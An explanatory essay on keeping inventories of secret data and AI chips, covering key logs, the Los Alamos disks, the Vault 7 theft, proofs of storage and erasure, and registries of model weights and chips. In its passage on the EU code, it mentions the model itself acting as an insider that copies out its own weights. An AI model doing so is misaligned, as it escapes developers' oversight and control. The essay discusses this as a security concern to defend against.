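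Some hand-held devices that carry electronic keys also log each key they receive, send or erase. At least every six months, someone other than the user has to review the log for unusual activity, such as transfers at odd hours or too many transfers. Some devices keep working when the log is full and overwrite the oldest entries, so a patient insider could let months of harmless transfers overwrite the record of a suspicious one.

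A more promising approach is to encrypt one key with another. The U.S. Navy treats the encrypted key as unclassified as long as the two are kept apart. Staff can destroy the encrypted key by erasing every copy of the second key and overwriting the encrypted data as soon as practical. Any stray copies of the encrypted data are then useless to a thief. But the custodian still has to be sure that no copy of the second key survives, which is the original problem applied to a much smaller file.

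Keys are also easier to protect than most secrets because they expire, whereas a stolen bomb design stays useful for decades. Once a command has switched to a new key, a thief with the old one can read only old messages that somebody recorded.

Accounts of this kind remain in use. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026) reproduces a current American defence checklist for running them.

### The disks that never existed

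Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on American nuclear weapons, used bar codes to track its classified disks. It adopted them after two hard drives disappeared from a vault in 2000 and later turned up behind a copy machine, according to *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos*, by the watchdog group POGO. Finding the drives corrected the count but could not show whether anyone had copied them while they were missing.

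The laboratory continued to lose track of storage media despite the bar codes. *Lab says missing classified data no threat to security* (Benke, 2004) reports that the laboratory could not account for ten disks in late 2003 and could not find another storage device in May 2004. A spokesman said that someone had probably destroyed or reused the device without doing the paperwork.

On 7 July 2004 an inventory found that two more disks were missing. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004), staff began searching more than 2,000 safes and vaults. On 15 July the laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, stopped all but the most critical work. Eight days later the energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, ordered every site in the department to stop using classified removable media from 26 July. Before a site could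 resume, it had to train its staff, put custodians in charge of the media and arrange a complete inventory, with weekly inventories to follow.

In August, reports began to circulate that the disks had never existed. *Missing Los Alamos Disks Never Gone* (2004) cites unnamed sources who said investigators had found the bar code stickers for the two disks still attached to their printed forms. The department reached the same conclusion in a memorandum of 21 January 2005, which Mason quotes in *‘Missing’ top-secret Los Alamos disks never existed*. Staff had entered bar codes for disks that they expected to make but never made. An FBI investigation supported this finding, according to the Associated Press's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005).

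By then the laboratory had suspended 19 people over the disks. AFP's *US admits 'missing' disks behind Los Alamos purge never existed* (2005) reports that the laboratory eventually fired four employees, a fifth resigned under threat of dismissal, and seven received reprimands. Full-scale work did not resume until October. The government also cut the University of California's fee for running the laboratory by $5.8 million, from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million. The Associated Press describes this as the largest such cut ever for a national laboratory.

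The government was punishing poor record-keeping, so the penalty was heavier than two stickers would seem to warrant. Linton Brooks, who headed the department's nuclear weapons agency, called the weaknesses in controlling classified material "absolutely unacceptable". He was even more concerned about safety failings discovered at about the same time. An official told AFP that the department had no regrets, because the search had exposed other people who were not doing their jobs.

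Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) quotes Senator Pete Domenici comparing the episode to a false positive in a medical test. The comparison is fair, because a stolen disk and a disk that was never made both leave a register entry with no matching disk. Searching more safes would not have distinguished the two cases, but the unused bar-code stickers did. The laboratory could have avoided the episode by adding a bar code to the register only after someone had scanned it on a finished disk.

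The longer-term remedy was to have fewer disks. Los Alamos had begun reducing its removable media a couple of years earlier and was supposed to eliminate them over the next several years. The department planned to move to diskless storage within five years. According to Network Computing's *Los Alamos Launches Monitoring System*, the laboratory also set up a web-based system to track the media it still had.

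Central storage leaves fewer objects to lose, and the computers that hold the data can record who opens each file. But it also lets anyone with broad network access reach a great deal of data. If nobody is recording what users do, this can be worse than keeping the data on disks in a cupboard.

### Vault 7

An inventory at Los Alamos raised an alarm when nothing was missing, but no alarm was raised when a CIA employee took an enormous amount of data. The agency learned of the theft on 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which became known as Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history and dates it to spring 2016, about a year earlier. The Office of Sen. Ron Wyden released redacted excerpts of the report in 2020 through *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity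 Following Damning CIA Report*.

The task force could not establish how much the employee had taken, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The CIA did not monitor what users did on the network where it developed the tools, and had no robust record of activity on the network's servers. Users shared administrator passwords, so even a log of account names might not have identified anyone. The network had no effective controls on removable media, and old data stayed available indefinitely. It still met all the agency's security requirements at the time.

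A fairly crude log would have narrowed the range. A record of how long each drive had been connected might have distinguished a copy of 180 gigabytes, which takes half an hour at 100 megabytes a second, from a copy of 34 terabytes, which takes nearly four days.

Without such a record, the task force had to draw conclusions from what WikiLeaks published. It judged that WikiLeaks had all the data from two of the network's systems, one for source code and one for shared documents. It had only moderate confidence that WikiLeaks lacked the "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of the tools. The folder was better protected than the rest and, at several terabytes, harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older code even though Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use.

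These are sensible arguments, but the last one depends on guessing how WikiLeaks would behave, and is little help in judging what the thief might have kept or given to someone else. The CIA conceded that if the thief had passed the data to a foreign state instead of a publisher, the agency might still not know of the loss. It added that this was true of the vast majority of data on its specialised systems.

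### What a custodian can prove about a file

Cryptography can give a verifier good evidence for some claims about data. A custodian can prove that it has a file, that it stores several copies, or that it has erased a device, although each proof depends on conditions that the verifier has to check.

A custodian can prove possession of a file without handing over all of it. Suppose the file has a million blocks, and the verifier holds the top value of a hash tree built over them. The verifier asks for 300 blocks at random, and the custodian returns them with the hashes that connect each one to the top. If the custodian had lost 1% of the blocks, the chance that all 300 requests would miss the lost ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

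The test would almost never detect a single missing block, though. The usual solution is to add redundant blocks beforehand, so that any 90% of the total is enough to rebuild the file. The file is then unrecoverable only if more than 10% of the blocks are missing, which 44 random requests would detect about 99% of the time. The verifier sees the blocks he requests, so the custodian should encrypt a secret file first. The test shows only that the custodian can obtain the blocks when asked, perhaps from a computer elsewhere.

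Proving that there are several copies takes more work, because a custodian with only one could use it to pass checks on three identical copies. The custodian must therefore make the copies different by encoding the file three times, with a different number each time. The encoding method takes an hour and has no shortcut for producing a single block. The verifier checks the encodings once and keeps the top hash of each. Later, the verifier requests random blocks from all three and allows ten seconds for the answer, which is too little time to recreate a missing encoding.

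A custodian that had discarded one encoded copy would need up to an hour to recreate it, so it would miss the deadline unless it had a computer 360 times faster than the verifier assumed. The test does not show that the copies are on separate machines. It also confirms only a minimum number of copies, since a custodian with seven would pass as easily as one with three.

To check that a device with exactly 64 gigabytes of memory has erased a file, a verifier can send it 64 gigabytes of random data and then ask for all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that had secretly kept one gigabyte of the file would have room for only 63 gigabytes of the new data and would have to guess the rest. At 100 megabytes a second, the test takes about 11 minutes in each direction.

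The verifier has to know the device's full capacity, because one hidden memory chip would defeat the test, and many ordinary drives contain spare memory that they don't report. The verifier also has to cut the device off from every other machine during the test, or it could move the old file elsewhere and fetch it back afterwards. A verifier could meet both conditions for a simple sensor in a shielded box, but could hardly do so for a working data centre.

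### Why nobody can prove that no other copy exists

None of these tests would find the drive that A's insider took home. The six registered devices contain the same data whether or not he made the seventh copy, so no test of those devices can show whether he did. The verifier would have to search his house, and then every other place where a drive could be.

The only other method is to track the file's history. If the verifier had watched every device that ever held the file since its creation, and had seen no copy leave, he could reasonably conclude that there were no others. This again relies on continuity of knowledge, but here remeasuring the stock cannot make up for a break. If a log fails for half an hour, somebody may have copied 180 gigabytes in that time.

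Destroying the registered copies doesn't solve the problem either, because even if A and B erased all six under perfect supervision, the insider would have the only remaining copy.

A custodian can still truthfully say that it has no evidence of other copies, but this is useful only to the extent that it would have found evidence if other copies existed. In the summer of 2016, the CIA could truthfully have said this about its hacking tools, which had already been copied without its knowledge.

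### Marking each copy

A custodian that can't rule out an unauthorised copy of a file may still be able to trace where one came from. The issuer can make each authorised copy slightly different without affecting its use. A document with 20 places where either of two wordings would do has 2²⁰ possible versions, enough for just over a million distinguishable copies. If a newspaper prints the document, the issuer can compare the wordings and find, say, that they match custodian A's second copy.

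A short extract is less conclusive. If it contains only five of the 20 places and the issuer assigned the wordings at random, there is about a 15% chance that at least one of the other five copies also matches it.

Even a perfect match identifies only the copy that leaked, not the person who leaked it. Everyone at A who could open that copy is a suspect, so investigators still need the access log. A could also claim that the issuer leaked the document to discredit it, since the issuer knows what is in every marked version. If A and the issuer were rival governments, this claim would be hard to refute. Cryptographers have designed schemes in which the issuer never sees the recipient's finished copy, though these are more complicated to run.

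Thieves can also remove the marks. A thief with two copies can compare them, find the roughly ten of the 20 places where they differ, and mix the wordings to produce a version that matches neither. Special codes can still identify at least one of the copies used, but the number of marks they need grows roughly with the square of the number of copies a thief might combine. Protecting against ten copies instead of two takes about 25 times as many marks. A thief with a single copy may not be able to find the marks, but he can paraphrase the text or pass on only its facts.

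Marking also complicates ordinary checks. Each marked copy has its own hash, so the register has to list the copies separately, and A and B can no longer compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same document. Some data can't be marked at all. Every copy of a cryptographic key, for example, has to be identical, because changing a single bit would stop it working.

The deterrent is therefore strongest against people who want to publish what they steal. A foreign intelligence service would keep the seventh copy to itself, so the issuer would have nothing to compare.

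## Inventories of AI chips and model weights

An inventory of model weights, like an inventory of any other data, covers only the copies that somebody registered. But running a large model also requires specialised AI chips, which only a few factories can make, and a verifier can track those chips in much the same way as nuclear fuel assemblies.

### Europe's registry of weights

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), asks developers of the most advanced models to keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". This applies to parameters (weights) that the developer has not released to the public.

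Suppose a developer keeps copies of a model's weights on four servers, in two backups and on one test machine. The registry should have seven entries. If an audit finds an eighth copy, somebody either forgot to register it or made it without permission.

The code combines the registry with measures that work while someone is copying. Developers are to control access to every device that stores weights, set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, encrypt stored weights, and limit how fast data can leave through the model's interfaces. The code also treats the model itself as an insider that might copy out its own weights. These measures probably do more to prevent theft than the registry does, but a developer needs the registry to know which devices to protect.

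The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the code or in another way. As of April 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek were not on the list of signatories. A signatory may replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same aim, but must justify the change to the Commission's AI Office.

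Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a report that describes its security measures but doesn't have to list the copies. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It could presumably ask for the registry, but would then have only the developer's own list. An internal registry helps a company check itself, but it doesn't provide a cross-check between custodians because no second custodian has recorded the same copies.

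RAND, an American research organisation, similarly recommends a central inventory of production models in a list of security controls for AI, along with hashes and digital signatures to detect altered weights. An inventory limited to production models would leave out experimental versions and the partly trained copies that developers save during training, some of which may be nearly as valuable. RAND also recommends regular backups, which protect against loss but create more copies to register and guard.

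### What three custodians could compare

A developer often stores model weights on a cloud company's machines and sometimes gives an outside evaluator a copy to test. All three could keep records for a verifier to compare.

| Entry | Developer | Cloud host | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Copy number, model version, hash | Devices rented to the developer | Version and hash of the copy received |
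| Location | Device and building | Device serial number and building | Device and building |
| Movement | Date and size of each transfer | Amount of data entering and leaving | Date of receipt |
| End | Date and method of deletion | Date the device was wiped or scrapped | Date the copy was deleted or returned |

Suppose the developer's registry lists one 1,000-gigabyte copy sent to the host on 3 May, but the host's network log shows 2,000 gigabytes arriving that day. The developer's registry alone would not show this discrepancy. The developer may have restarted a failed transfer, or somebody may have sent a second copy without registering it.

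The comparison has limits even when everybody is honest. The host usually can't read encrypted weights, so it can confirm how much data arrived but not what the data was. Many evaluators never hold a copy, because they use the model remotely or on the developer's own hardware. If the developer also owns the data centre, the first two columns come from the same company. None of these records can prove that no other copies exist.

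The European code puts duties only on the developer, so the other two columns are possible but not required. Two American plans would have given the government its own information about weights. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed quarterly reports from companies that train very large models or run very large computing clusters. Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024) explains that BIS would then have asked these companies further questions, including who owned and possessed the weights. The proposal was meant to implement an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The other plan was an export control on the weights of advanced models. BIS never enforced this control, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed it in November 2026.

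### A chip's life in records

A full registry would track each chip from manufacture to destruction. At most stages, at least two organisations already have a reason to keep a record.

| Stage | Registry entry | Records to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number and test result | Output of the chip factory and of the packaging plant |
| Sale | Buyer, date and serial numbers | Seller's invoice and buyer's purchase record |
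| Shipment | Origin, route and destination | Carrier's papers, export declaration, import declaration |
| Installation | Building and server | Operator's equipment list and power use |
| Resale | New owner and location | Reports from both parties |
| Failure | Date and fault | Maker's record of returned parts |
| Destruction | Date and method | Recycler's certificate or a witness's report |

Suppose a maker sells 10,000 chips to an operator in Malaysia. A year later the operator reports that it has installed 9,400, sold 400 and scrapped 200 that failed. The figures add up to 10,000, but the buyer reports receiving only 250 chips, and the maker has received only 120 of the failed ones. That leaves 150 sold chips and 80 scrapped chips unaccounted for, and inspectors still have to count the 9,400 reported as installed.

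Comparing customs records might have exposed a recent alleged smuggling scheme in Taiwan. Authorities there accuse nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and 74 of the servers reached China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, the suspects declared Japan as the destination. If the servers never entered Japan, Taiwan's export records would list shipments missing from Japan's import records.

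A count of servers, like a count of fuel assemblies, can be wrong because some of the items are dummies. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over servers that an intermediary had bought for about $2.5 billion. According to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*, the indictment alleges that at least $510 million worth of equipment was diverted to China and that the defendants used replica servers to fool inspectors. They are also accused of moving identification labels between machines. None of this has been proved in court, but a registry that relied on stickers would be vulnerable to the same label swapping.

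### Asking a chip where it is

Modern AI chips can identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, which is much harder to move to another machine than a sticker. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes combining this signature with a distance test, in which a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times its signed reply.

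Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip in Johor, Malaysia, answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is within 400 km of the server. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply by fibre, and the smuggler could lengthen that time but not shorten it.

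A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean a bad connection. No reply at all could mean that the chip is broken, switched off or in China, so somebody still has to visit. The method works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from another machine.

Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, has its own system, Fleet Intelligence. Customers install software that monitors their GPUs (the processors most AI systems run on), including their location. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The company at first required enrolment only from Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status. It now requires all "neoclouds" (specialised AI cloud companies) outside the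 United States to run the software, and plans physical checks after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It has not disclosed what happens to customers that refuse.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia says tens of millions of its GPUs are in service in approved countries, so coverage is roughly 1% at best. Nvidia is also an awkward verifier. Only Nvidia knows which chips it sold to whom, but it loses customers and reputation if it finds that many of them have gone to China.

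### American reporting rules in late 2026

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that recipients with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The reports are due by the first business day of the month after each transaction, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That is about a month earlier than the IAEA's deadline for reports on nuclear material.

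The reports give BIS the sender's record of the transfer. Malaysia could supply the receiver's record. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Comparing the two governments' figures would come close to transit matching. The power figures would also help check the number of chips. If a centre declares 10,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each, they should draw about 10 megawatts when fully used, so a centre that never draws more than 6 megawatts either has idle chips or doesn't have all of them.

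The rule also covers who uses the chips, which a location registry would not record. An investment manager quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) says that American controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". A company in Shenzhen can rent chips in Johor without any chip leaving its registered location. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide companies based in China, or in certain other countries, with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the data centre refuses to share what it knows about its customers' ownership, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first.

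The Chip Security Act, which is still a bill, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it as of November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). An industry group that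 includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but that objection is harder to sustain now that Nvidia has decided to impose tracking on its foreign customers.

### How many chips are missing

Estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China vary widely. The figures below come from C4ADS, a non-profit that studies trade records; Epoch AI, a research institute; SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm; and two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Institute for Progress (IFP). Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports the think tanks' figures.

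| Source | Estimate | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million, 2023–2025 | A count from trade records |
| CNAS | 140,000 chips in 2024 | An estimate for one year |
| IFP | 276,000 chips in 2026 | An assumption that 4% of planned American output is smuggled |
| Epoch AI | 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) | A cumulative estimate that allows for undetected smuggling |
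| SemiAnalysis | More than 1.5 gigawatts of hardware in recent years | A model of where chips go after production |

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so one newer chip may count as several. The C4ADS figure is a minimum. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* points out that it includes only chips the records name explicitly, and smugglers have a strong incentive to misdescribe them.

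The SemiAnalysis figure is hard to compare with the others because the firm did not publish a chip count. Tom's Hardware divided 1.5 gigawatts by the 700-watt rating of an H200, which has about the same computing power as an H100, and got 2.14 million chips. That is above Epoch's interval. But if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and the rest of the server, and these double the power per chip, the count falls to 1.07 million, which is well inside the interval. The SemiAnalysis figure may also cover part of 2026.

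Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than half of one per cent of its controlled products (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). Half of one per cent of 20 million GPUs would still be 100,000. The true share may be higher, because court cases include only smuggling that was detected and prosecuted.

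Epoch's range is the most useful of these figures because it shows how little anyone knows. The top of the range is more than five times the bottom, and the result depends on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected and how much of the suspect equipment reached China. A registry would replace some of this guesswork with a list, by serial number, of chips that their owners can't account for. Some of those chips would turn out to have been stored in a warehouse or scrapped rather than smuggled.

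### A treaty for chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose measures that go much further than export control. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Several existing models, including DeepSeek-R1, already exceed the higher limit.

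To enforce this, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor what they do. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but two weeks to reach 10²². The limit of 16 therefore does little to stop small unapproved runs, but it makes the banned runs impractical unless someone has a large hidden stock. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in a little over two days. If Epoch's central estimate is right, smuggled chips alone would be enough for 66 clusters of that size.

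Finding the existing chips would be the hard part. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, monitoring of power consumption, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. They expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to chips at first, because tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms that could show what a chip is doing still have to be developed. They think the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

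### What exists and what is proposed

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal registry of weights under the EU code | Applies to signatories' most advanced unreleased models |
| Matching of weight records between developer, host and evaluator | Not required by the EU code |
| Monthly exporter reports to BIS | In force for exempt shipments to five countries |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Running on more than 100,000 GPUs; newly compulsory for foreign neoclouds |
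| Malaysian disclosure of GPU imports and power use | Announced |
| Tracking under the Chip Security Act | In the planned defence bill, not yet law |
| International registry of all large chip stocks | Draft only |

### Objections

A registry that starts in 2027 will miss the chips that makers sold before then. The untracked share should shrink every year as those chips wear out and become obsolete, though this may take longer than the registry's supporters hope. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with Nvidia's A100, a five-year-old chip, have tripled in price, so buyers evidently still want old chips. An opening declaration would help, in which operators list the chips they have on a fixed date and makers supply their past sales for comparison. As with South Africa's uranium, the two records would probably nearly match, and somebody would have to decide whether the remaining discrepancy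 was acceptable.

Companies also worry about secrecy, since rivals could use a list of chips by location to learn who is building what, and an enemy could use it to choose targets. Companies could report confidentially to a single verifier, as in nuclear safeguards, or publish cryptographic commitments to their lists. Neither option fully satisfies a custodian that doesn't trust the verifier's government, as Iran's refusals show. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme could leak sensitive information.

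Efficiency gains are a more serious problem for chip counting. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful to a bomb maker in ten years as today, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips now would take 1,250 after three years, and a hidden stock too small to matter today would become dangerous without growing. Verifiers could lower their thresholds, but they would then have to track many more small owners. Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research into better algorithms, but policing what researchers work on is far more intrusive than counting hardware and much harder to verify.

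An inventory of copies is useless for openly released weights, because anyone can download another copy. Chip records still give some indication of who can run a model on a large scale or train a better one. A single open release can also weaken the accounting for weights that are still secret, because the European code exempts a model from its security measures if at least one openly available model is more capable. If one company openly releases a model that is more capable than those of five competitors, the code no longer requires the five to keep registries for those models.
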